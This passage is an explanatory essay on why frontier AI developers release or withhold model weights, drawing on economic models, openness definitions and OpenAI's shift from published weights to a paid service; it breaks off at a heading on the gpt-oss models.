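# Open and Closed Frontier AI Models: How Funding, Competition and Policy Shape Release

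## What can be open in an AI model, and the claim about ecosystems

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers differ in how much of these models they share. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, keep their best models on computers they control and sell access. Others, including several leading Chinese developers, publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. This choice affects who can study a model, who can compete with its maker, and what a government can still do after the release. One explanation is that the choice depends less on developers' stated principles than on their surroundings: how many laboratories work in the field, who funds them, and what else they have to sell.

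### The parts of a model

A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them can use the model without the developer's help. But nobody can use the weights to reconstruct the full list of training documents or the methods the developer tried and dropped.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts what a developer could release into three main categories: datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the text for the main training run, the worked examples and human preferences used to shape the model afterwards, and the questions used to test it. The code covers filtering the data, training, testing and running the model. The weights come in several versions, including the base model, compressed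 copies, and checkpoints, which are snapshots from partway through training. A developer can publish almost any of these and withhold the rest, and each published part can have its own licence, documentation and safeguards.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups the parts of an AI model by what outsiders could do with them. Access to the model lets people query or adapt it. Test results and information about the data help them judge its risks. A technical paper, the training code and the training settings help them reproduce it. Developers withhold data because of privacy, consent and intellectual property, and withhold the paper, code and settings because of competition and fear of misuse. The groups overlap, since outsiders who have all the code still need the original data to reproduce a model.

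### From closed models to open-source AI

Solaiman's scale has six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Two levels differ mainly in the interface and another concerns timing, so four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything | None that outsiders can confirm |
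| Hosted access | Answers from a service, sometimes with limited customisation | Weights, data, training code | Anthropic's Claude Fable models |
| Downloadable weights | The weights and the means to run them | Usually the data and much of the method | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Open-source AI | Weights, code, and the data or a detailed account of it | Little beyond data it cannot legally share | The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo |

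The gap in the first row is unavoidable, because a developer can finish a model and tell no one. Solaiman's own example was Gopher, a language model that Google's DeepMind announced in 2021 without giving the public any access. This row may matter more in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected the laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but it is a reason to remember that comparisons of "open" and "closed" models include only those the public knows about.

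A developer that hosts its model can charge for use, watch for abuse and cut off customers. It permanently loses these controls if it publishes the weights, because no one can recall downloaded copies. It can also lose them through a leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

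A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranks first in Artificial Analysis's November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any moment. Few people own hardware that can run it, so most users will rent access from one of the more than a dozen companies that host it. Their advantage over customers of a closed model is mainly that they can choose who hosts the model and later move elsewhere.

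A developer can release different models with different degrees of openness. Google sells access to its Gemini models and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has done the same with gpt-oss. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that the weights of models that are lightweight or behind the cutting edge may serve only limited uses. For the frontier, it is therefore more informative to ask whether a company publishes the weights of its best model than whether it publishes any.

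### The Open Source Initiative's definition and Mozilla's check

"Open source" has a settled meaning for ordinary software, which a nonprofit, the Open Source Initiative, maintains. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, carries over four freedoms from software: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To grant them, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the Initiative calls "data information", which must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

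Data information does not always include the data itself. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes of training data by what the law allows. Developers must share data that is free to redistribute. For data that is public, or that others can obtain (perhaps for a fee), they must say where to get it. They must describe data they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. Critics want all training data published, arguing that anything less weakens transparency and security. The Initiative replies that this rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. That reply is fair for medical data, but outsiders still have to trust the developer's description of the private data.

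Volunteers who tested the definition found that OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project met it. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they had missing parts, unsuitable legal terms or both. None of the models that passed was a frontier model.

More recent releases have not closed that gap. In August 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Initiative requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Most of the ten points in the Initiative's older definition for software concern licence terms, which a developer can satisfy without revealing anything about training. A permissive licence is therefore a poor guide to a model's openness. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the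 Initiative has approved, but the Initiative warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that this does not show they meet the AI definition.

The check of sixteen selected releases shows that "open" nearly always means open-weight among prominent models. But at least one developer does publish its data. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

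### Enclosure and secrecy

Closing a model can involve enclosure and secrecy. Enclosure means turning something people shared into property whose owner controls access. Secrecy means withholding information about how a developer built or tested a model, regardless of who holds the weights.

The term "enclosure" comes from English history. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, describes how, between roughly 1600 and 1800, landowners brought common land under private ownership and villagers lost their rights to graze animals and gather wood on it. The legal scholar James Boyle later called the twentieth-century expansion of copyright and patents a "second enclosure movement". Williams argues that AI makes another enclosure possible. Companies train models on text that millions of people wrote, most of the models' value comes from that text, and very little of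 the revenue goes back to the writers.

Unlike a fenced pasture, which villagers can no longer use, an encyclopedia article remains available after a company has trained on it. Williams grants that the two kinds of enclosure work differently, and bases the argument on private gain and on damage to the communities that maintain the commons, for instance through floods of machine-written submissions. "Enclosure" is safer as a narrower term for the shift from sharing models to controlling access to them. Solaiman's timeline shows developers releasing language models fairly openly until OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, after which closed and limited releases became more common, especially for large models from large companies.

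Secrecy grew over the same years. In 2023 *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, by Vipra and Korinek, described increasing secrecy about the technical specifications of frontier models. But enclosure and secrecy do not always occur together. DeepMind kept Gopher's weights but published a long technical paper on the model, which is enclosure with rather little secrecy. The French company Mistral did the reverse with Mixtral. It released the weights in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Open Source Initiative approves, so the model must have failed the volunteers' test because parts were missing, not because of its legal terms. Anyone could run, sell or retrain Mixtral, but no one outside Mistral could check what it had learned from, or whether its training data included the questions in a published test.

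Many open-weight releases include only the finished weights, as AI World observes, and withhold the data, methods and tools. The chipmaker Nvidia discloses more, publishing recipes and some of the later-stage training data for its Nemotron models. Separate scoring systems rate how much each developer discloses. Secrecy limits what researchers can study. With OLMo's full training data and checkpoints, researchers could add new facts to the data and watch the model memorise and forget them. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites that study as one that weights alone would not have permitted.

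### The claim about surroundings

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) argues that the structure of the field explains why some developers close their models and others do not. Only a few funders could pay for years of research without revenue. Researchers moved among a handful of laboratories and took the same habits with them. Fletcher and Khan's map of the field links about 60 people to around 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre. They argue that in this "insular development ecosystem", the model became an asset to protect, and selling access through a hosted service became the normal way to earn from it. Projects that needed patience or public coordination tended to stall.

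The general claim is that concentrated ecosystems push developers towards closed commercial models, while diversified ecosystems make open release possible. The first half is the stronger claim, and an open frontier model from a developer in a concentrated ecosystem would count against it. The second half is only that open release is possible, so a closed model from a diversified ecosystem would not refute it.

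Fletcher and Khan present much of their account as hypothesis, and their evidence cannot settle it. The five developers they trace in detail (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft) are all American, share staff and suppliers, and have mostly built their businesses on hosted products. The supposed cause and effect are both nearly constant across these developers, so no one can tell whether they are connected. A proper test needs developers whose surroundings differ, starting with Mistral, which Fletcher and Khan call a partial counterexample.

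It also needs a clearer idea of "diversified", which can mean at least three things.

An open ecosystem can mean one with many laboratories rather than few. No single developer can then keep the technology closed, and a newcomer may publish its model's weights to get noticed. But counting laboratories can mislead, because ten that depend on the same investors and chip supplier are less independent than they look.

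On a second reading, the claim is about firms that have several businesses rather than one. A company that makes its money from chips, cloud computing or advertising can afford to give a model away, while a company with only the model to sell cannot easily do so. This reading can contradict the first. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a concentrated industry and suggest that the best hope for open-source AI may, ironically, be a "rogue" technology giant that chooses openness. If they are right, a market of very few firms could still produce open models, provided one of those firms makes its money from another business.

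The third reading is about mixed public and private funding. A ministry or a charity may want a published model for its own sake, but scale is a difficulty. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that 96% of recent AI advances come from industry, along with a dissenting view that the barrier is access to computing power, not the type of institution. If the dissenters are right, public money will produce open frontier models only where it buys a great deal of computing power.

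Some rival explanations have little to do with ecosystems. Solaiman found that the most open systems came mainly from small organisations founded in order to be open, so an organisation's purpose may matter more than its surroundings. The same survey found that language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open and more powerful ones closed, which concern about misuse or a commercial motive could explain equally well. Open release may also help create a diverse field, rather than result from one, because published weights let new firms start without training a model from scratch.

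### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to separate these explanations for a particular developer. The first is who pays for the model, which could be investors who expect the model itself to earn a return, a parent company with other profits, a government, or donors. The second is what the developer sells. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) shows why this is a separate question. A company that hosts its own model earns from controlled access, a platform company gains if its model becomes the standard, and a cloud provider can profit whether models are open or closed.

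The next two questions are how many rivals the developer has, counting only those with their own funds and staff, and how far ahead it is. A developer has more reason to protect a large lead, since a small one soon loses value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate roughly how much the size of the lead matters. Over the period it covers, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell by about half. In the economic model, that change alone raises the share of the market that goes to something other than a paid proprietary model from 19% to 39%. A trailing developer has less income to lose by publishing its weights, whatever its ecosystem looks like, so its decision to publish them is weak evidence for any of the three readings.

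The last factor is government policy, which has pushed both towards and away from openness. The Biden administration asked American firms to secure their model weights. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that American limits on China's access to advanced computing may have made open, adaptable models more valuable to China. The US Department of Energy now has an open-models initiative for science. A state can therefore favour openness because it is behind or because it wants a tool for its researchers, and neither motive depends on how many AI laboratories it has.

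## When a developer gains by releasing weights

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up money it could have made by selling access, yet some profit-making companies have published expensive models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) analyzes when this could be profitable, which depends on what else the company owns. ("GPTs" here means general-purpose technologies, inventions with uses across the economy.) If the company uses language models in its own products and outsiders improve the model it published, it loses access fees but its products get better.

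### Fees now or a better model later

Habibi's economic model contains many software producers, each of which can build a language model into what it sells. They stand along a line from 0 to 1, with those that have the most use for a language model near 0 and those that have the least near 1. In each period a producer picks a language model and decides how much computing power to spend on using it. Its profit is

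profit = e^(−γx) × (q × k)^α − k − P

where x is the producer's place on the line, q is the quality of the language model, k is the computing power and P is the licence fee. The constant γ sets how fast usefulness falls along the line. The constant α is below 1, so each extra unit of computing power adds less than the one before.

Anyone can use language model B for free. A single firm owns a better model, A, and every producer between 0 and m, so m is the firm's share of the applications. If m is 0.2, the firm owns the fifth of applications that gain most from language models.

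Suppose the firm keeps A closed. It charges outside producers a fee, which some pay while the rest use B. Habibi assumes that use improves a language model, so the firm's own use improves A, and the producers who chose B improve B. Now suppose the firm releases A. The fees end for good, every producer switches to A because it is both free and better, and everyone's use improves it. The quality of A in the next period is then

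closed: q + ψ × (the firm's own computing power)

released: q + ψ × (the firm's own computing power) + φ × (everyone else's)

where ψ and φ measure how well use turns into improvement. The firm adds up the profits it expects either way, counting later profits for less, and takes the larger total. A closed firm can still release in a later period, but it can never take a release back.

The size of the firm's lead matters because outsiders pay for A only to the extent that it beats B. With Habibi's baseline settings, a language model 10% better than the free one adds about 8% to a producer's profit before the fee, so no producer would pay more than that. A 1% lead adds only about 0.8%. A firm with a small lead therefore loses little by releasing its model and still gains from outsiders' work. Habibi shows that the firm releases if its lead is below a certain threshold and stays closed if it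 is above.

Two side results complicate the split between open and closed firms. A firm that plans to stay closed charges less than the fee that would earn it the most today, because every customer it prices out helps improve B. Its attitude to open-source work in general also depends on its lead. A firm with a small lead wants outsiders to be good at improving models, because it is going to release anyway, while one with a large lead would rather they were bad at it. As its lead grows, the same company could go from funding open-source projects to lobbying for limits on them within a few years, without any change in its principles.

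### Why a moderate share favours release

Habibi then varies m, the firm's share of the applications, and finds that the largest lead at which the firm would still release its weights first rises and then falls as m increases.

A firm with almost no applications of its own has little use for a better model except to sell it, so it keeps the weights closed and charges fees. As its share of applications grows, improvements to A raise the profits of more of its own products, and release becomes attractive even with a fair-sized lead. But a firm that owned most of the applications would have few outsiders to learn from, and its own use would already be improving A quickly. Its fees would also fall because it would have fewer outside customers, but in Habibi's simulations the benefit of release shrinks faster.

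Making the application market less concentrated can give a model's owner more or less reason to release it, depending on how concentrated the market was at the start. If a regulator splits a firm with 20% of all applications into twenty firms with 1% each, the one that inherits the language model has less reason to release it than the original firm did. Splitting a firm that owned nearly all applications could have the opposite effect.

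Habibi examined US patent applications that involve generating text and measured the share of their technical categories that each company's own applications covered. IBM covered 25%, Google 13%, Microsoft 12% and Meta 11%. These shares can overlap, and they measure the breadth of a company's research rather than its sales. They suggest that even the largest companies each cover a modest share of the uses of language models, so they are probably not at the far end of the curve, where size discourages release. The data don't support a more precise conclusion, because the position of the curve's peak depends on settings that Habibi chose for illustration and warns readers not to take literally.

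The concentration in this argument is also of applications, not laboratories. Habibi considers only one developer's choice and leaves competition between developers to later work. The inverted U therefore supports the idea that firms with several businesses can afford to release weights, but it provides little evidence about whether a field with many laboratories would be more open than one with few.

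### What developers have done

Habibi also tested whether developers were less likely to release a model's weights when it had a larger lead over open models. The test covered 86 language models and defined the lead as the gap between a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects scored out of 100, and the score of the best open model available when the model came out. Each 10 points of lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release.

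A 20-point lead over the best open model lowers the chance of release by 20 to 22 percentage points. If a developer had a hypothetical 60% chance of releasing a model that only matched the best open one, a 20-point lead would reduce that chance to about 39%. The estimate is quite uncertain because it rests on so few models, and a drop of roughly 8 to 32 points would fit the data. The straight-line method also fails near 0% and 100%, since a developer that started at 15% would end up below zero. The example is already out of date, because nobody can lead by 20 points on a test that stops at 100 once the best open model scores above 80. There is no reason to expect a 10-point lead on a harder test to have the same effect as on this one.

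The type of developer mattered too. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release a model than other developers with a similar lead. But large technology firms were 21 points more likely to release than other for-profits, making them about as likely to release as universities and nonprofits. This fits the theory, although the "large technology firms" were only Google, Meta and Microsoft. Every model also counts equally in the data, so one of Google's small open models affects the results as much as its closed flagship.

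Once Habibi accounted for a model's lead over the best open model, its absolute score made no visible difference. This is evidence against developers holding models back because of a concern about misuse that grows with capability alone. But a careful developer might consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow, which also depends on the lead. The regression therefore cannot show whether developers are protecting their income or are worried about adding to the danger.

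The theory also depends on outsiders doing useful work after a release. Habibi tracked about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023. Their activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to that of about 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects, depending on the method and the period. Language-model research was booming that spring for other reasons, and Habibi does not claim firm proof that the release caused the increase. More activity also doesn't show that the work improved Meta's own products, as the theory requires.

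Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure that return in *Competing for the Future of AI*. In data covering July 2023 to October 2025, they counted how many developers built on each of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. Each additional 100 developers building on a model was associated with a next-generation model that scored about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large effect, but the estimate is based on 62 pairs of successive models and barely meets the loosest standard commonly used for statistical significance.

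Jamison and Yu's main finding is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that firms release models mostly for later gains, as outsiders' work contributes to the next generation. This agrees with Habibi, but their method favours that answer. They set the costs of openness to match what firms actually chose, then attribute whatever the short-run benefits don't explain to the value of better future models. If a firm released a model to please a government or attract staff, the estimate could count that motive as expected improvement. All 95 models are open, so the data cannot show why other developers stay closed.

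Jamison and Yu found that among weaker models, more open ones were used more. This effect shrank as quality rose, and the estimates imply that it turns negative above about 0.43 on the quality scale, on which the median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. They suggest that the best open models are too big for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to download them is worth less. If they are right, a developer near the frontier gains less from releasing its weights and also gives up more in fees.

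### Complements and the "rogue" giant

A company may release weights to benefit from outsiders' improvements. It may also do so because it sells a complement, which is a product, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, that sells better when models are cheap and plentiful.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use a similar phrase for something slightly different. In *Old Moats for New Models* they discuss "complementary assets", which are the things a company needs before it can make money from an invention. For AI models they list six:

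- the computing power to train a model;
- the capacity to run it for customers;
- expertise in safety and governance;
- influence over the tests that buyers use to compare models;
- training data that is not public;
- feedback from users, if it makes the model better and so attracts more users.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a handful of firms to control the leading models, with smaller companies building applications on top, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. They argue that neither patents nor secrecy will protect knowledge about models for long, because engineers change jobs, researchers publish, and rivals work out methods for themselves. But a newcomer that knows how to build a model still has to find chips, data and customers, which a few large companies already have. Strict safety rules could strengthen these companies' position, since they can better afford to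 comply.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj hope that a "rogue" giant will release a model. Meta was the obvious candidate when they wrote. Such a company would have several selfish reasons to do so. It could use outsiders' improvements in its own products, and a free, standard model would help it sell services built on top. It would also gain influence over how the rest of the industry works, and it might attract researchers who want others to be able to use their work.

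Owning a cloud computing business can contribute to both market concentration and the open release of models. Newcomers find such a business hard to match, which keeps the market concentrated. Its owner also earns money from other people's models, so releasing weights costs it less.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj acknowledge that this is a fragile basis for openness. One company can change its mind, and they point out that Google has at times tightened its control over Android, its nominally open phone software. Android also never led to many new phone operating systems. They expect something similar with AI, where a good free model lowers the profit others can make from building models and so pushes new firms towards applications. Habibi's model gives a related result. Small and large firms both find it worthwhile to develop a new AI model when the best free one is poor, but only the larger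 firms do as it improves. An open release can therefore reduce the number of companies that make models, even if it helps thousands of companies that use them.

### If a government requires openness

A government could require firms to open their models if they won't do so by choice. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study how an established developer would respond.

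The game has two periods. In the first, the established developer (the incumbent) sets a fee and a level of openness. A second company, the deployer, pays to use the model and adapts it into a product for the public. The more open the model is, the cheaper it is to adapt. In the second period, a rival developer arrives, and the deployer chooses between the two developers.

Openness in the first period helps the rival, which learns from what the incumbent disclosed. But the incumbent has an advantage of its own. The deployer's staff have got to know its model, so adapting it further costs less than starting again with another one. Xu and colleagues call this the "data flywheel" and write its strength as k. If both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, the incumbent keeps the deployer as long as

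k × (use in the first period) ≥ openness in the first period

An incumbent's openness falls and then rises as its flywheel gets stronger. An incumbent with a weak flywheel cannot keep the deployer, so it opens fully and charges a high fee until the deployer leaves. One with a middling flywheel discloses little, because that is the only way it can keep the deployer. One with a strong flywheel cuts its fee and discloses more, because heavy use in the first period ties the deployer to its model.

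If a regulator requires full openness, an incumbent that would have competed for the second period can no longer win it, so it charges the high fee to earn what it can in the first. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap" and prove that the rule makes society as a whole worse off when the flywheel is stronger than a certain threshold.

To gauge how often that would happen, the table applies the formulas to the values Xu and colleagues use in their charts, where full openness is 1.5 and k can be at most 0.267.

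| Flywheel strength (k) | Openness the incumbent chooses | First-period fee | Effect of the rule on total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | 1.5 | High | None, since the incumbent is already fully open |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.3 to 0.4 | High | More than doubles it |
| 0.24 to 0.257 | 1.1 to 1.4 | Low | Raises it by up to about 18% |
| 0.257 to 0.267 | 1.4 to 1.5 | Low | Lowers it by up to about 9% |

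With these values, the trap exists but is small. The rule does harm only in a narrow band at the top, where the incumbent would have been almost fully open anyway, and it does a lot of good in the middle. Other values would give other bands, and nobody has measured k for a real company. The result suggests that a firm can respond to a disclosure rule by raising its prices, but it is a weak argument against such rules in general.

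The game also fits some kinds of openness better than others. It assumes that the incumbent keeps charging a fee however open it is, which makes sense if openness means explaining how a model works. The assumption makes less sense for weights published under a permissive licence, because users can run the model without paying the developer. Xu and colleagues also leave out differences in quality between developers, on the grounds that rivals now catch up quickly, whereas in Habibi's account the decision to release depends on the developer's lead over the free alternative. Under both approaches, a developer that does not expect to stay ahead has little reason to keep its model closed.

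### Why the number of laboratories matters anyway

A field with more developers can produce more open models even if no developer's incentives change, because one release is enough to give everyone that model's weights.

Suppose each laboratory has a 20% chance of releasing its best model, and that each decides independently. The chance that none of n laboratories releases is 0.8^n, so the chance that at least one does is

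1 − 0.8^n

With three laboratories this comes to 49%, and with ten, 89%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true chance and it surely differs between laboratories.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the laboratories decide independently. If all ten followed the same cue, such as the opinion of a shared investor, they would all release or all hold back, and the chance of at least one release would be 20%, the same as for a single laboratory. If they followed a shared cue half the time and decided independently the other half, the chance would be about 55%. If three funders controlled the ten laboratories and each made one decision for all of its own, the chance would be the same as for three independent laboratories. Shared circumstances can have the same effect as shared owners. American limits on chip exports, for instance, affect every Chinese laboratory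 at once.

A first release may also make other developers more likely to release, because it raises the quality of the best open model and so cuts their lead over it. If Habibi's estimate applied here, a release that cut a rival's lead by 10 points would raise that rival's chance of releasing by about 10 percentage points. Open models would then arrive in clusters, though the chance of a first release would be unchanged.

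The calculation also assumes that adding laboratories does not make each one weaker. If the same money and chips are split among ten laboratories instead of three, an open release becomes more likely, but the released model may be further from the frontier. Adding laboratories also raises the chance of a release that most people would regret, because even if nine out of ten judge a model too dangerous to publish, the tenth can still publish something similar.

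### Who controls the chips, data and distribution

The most serious doubt is whether publishing weights changes very much. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West examine the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that go into AI systems. They accept that the most open systems allow some outside scrutiny and let people build on existing models. But they find that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI, and that large companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase it. Azoulay takes a similar view from economics in MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, where he calls it a myth that open models will lead to "an entrepreneurial free-for-all".

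People can run open models on their own computers, but the software they use may still depend on large companies. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary machines, through 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals without a company behind them made about 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026, as chipmakers, other companies and the project's core team took over more of the work. The code for Nvidia's chips received nearly twice as many changes as the code for any other maker's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to download open models.

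Large companies are present here too, but the same study also contains evidence that openness can loosen their control. By March 2026 llama.cpp worked with 17 kinds of hardware interface, including ones for chips from Apple, Intel, AMD, Huawei and Qualcomm, which have little or no share of the market for AI chips in the cloud. People who run models at home therefore have a wider choice of chips than people who run them in the cloud. Lee and colleagues also cite research which found that open models can increase competition among the companies that host them. Openness has therefore moved control to different companies in some places and loosened it in others.

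Foster gives another partial answer in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*. He grants that the leading firms are powerful and that companies building on their models may come to depend on them, but he compares open release to outsourcing. Manufacturers outsourced work that earned them little, and some of it became profitable for the suppliers when technology changed. Companies that adapt open models could likewise learn enough to compete later. Developers sometimes give away methods as well as weights. DeepSeek, for example, has published ways of running its models with less computing power, which slightly reduces the advantage of owning many chips. Foster presents this as a possibility created by competition between the leading firms, and the comparison with outsourcing can't establish more than that.

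The critique and the economic theory conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Widder, Whittaker and West examine how openness affects concentration, while Habibi, like Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, mostly asks what leads firms to be open. A large company has good reason to publish its weights precisely when it expects to keep its chips, data and customers, and fewer would publish if doing so put those at risk.

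The critique is strongest on training. Many companies can run a published model and compete on price, but none of them can produce the next version without the chips and data that went into the first. They have to wait for the developer to release it, and with each new model the developer may decide that its lead is large enough to keep the weights private and charge for access.

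## OpenAI: from published weights to a paid service

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 and GPT-2, but in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through a hosted service, and it has kept the weights of its best models private ever since. Over roughly the same years, it changed from a nonprofit funded by donations into a company that relied on Microsoft. It is therefore the most natural example of concentrated funding leading to closed models, although its founders already expected to share less when they had several donors and nothing to sell.

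### What the founders promised and what they told each other

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, proposed to Elon Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. His message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit. OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. Nine donors, including Musk, Altman and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion.

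OpenAI promised less in the post than people sometimes remember. It encouraged its staff to publish papers but did not commit to publishing every model, and the post does not mention weights.

Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever told the other founders that the openness would be temporary. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. So as the technology got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". In the longer quotation in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, he adds that sharing everything was still the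 right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The Independent reported that Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI published this email in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk, so it had good reason to choose one that helped its case. But the email was written in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect and no large investor to please. The remark about recruitment also suggests that openness was partly a way to compete for staff, and that OpenAI would need it less once it could attract them with money and reputation.

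OpenAI gave the public a milder version on an early mission page. It said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Outsiders therefore had notice that OpenAI might withhold technology for safety reasons, but not that it might do so for revenue.

Money was already a problem by 2018. Musk donated $38 million over several years, and in February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". He left the board that month. In December, according to OpenAI's own timeline, he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

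### GPT-2 and the capped-profit company

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model, saying that people could use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument, because each delay gave others a chance to study the smaller model and prepare for the next.

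In March 2019, between the first and second of these releases, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment. Investors' profits were capped at an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* cites a 2019 report that put the cap at 100 times the investment, while even the top one percent of American venture capital funds return about 29 times. With a cap this high, investors had nearly the usual reasons to want revenue. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July.

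OpenAI held GPT-2 back in February, before Microsoft invested, and published it in full nine months later, after the investment. If OpenAI had seen the model as an asset, it probably would not have given it away. It may still have been planning the company by February, and a model "too dangerous to release" may have been good publicity for a laboratory seeking money.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the growth of secrecy

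GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing its size (175 billion weights), its architecture and the mixture of text it learned from. When OpenAI began selling access in June, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would fund research, few organisations could run such a large model anyway, and a hosted service made it easier to respond to misuse. In September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

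OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published an account of how it had built the model. It still released the weights of models it was not then selling as products, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021, and the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022.

Altman considered releasing a language model too. On 1 October 2022, he told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability AI or someone else did. The email came out in the lawsuit, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced it. Altman wrote that a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Habibi's model predicts this effect on new entrants, which Altman gave as a reason to publish. OpenAI did not release such a model for almost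 three years.

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion, bringing its total to $13 billion. In March OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data, training method and the amount of computing power used. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Sutskever went further that year, saying he expected it to become obvious within a few years that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise" (quoted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

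The two reasons in the GPT-4 report, competition and safety, are hard to separate. Hiding the number of weights does little to prevent ordinary misuse, because a scammer can use GPT-4 without knowing it. It does slow down competitors, which could also be a safety benefit if having fewer laboratories racing to build such models makes an accident less likely. But a company concerned only with its commercial interests would also hide the number.

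According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk's lawyers blamed Microsoft's money, arguing in court that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing after the $10 billion deal. But OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private since 2020, about three years before the deal. The deal's timing fits the secrecy of the GPT-4 report much better. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

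### The gpt-oss models of August 2025

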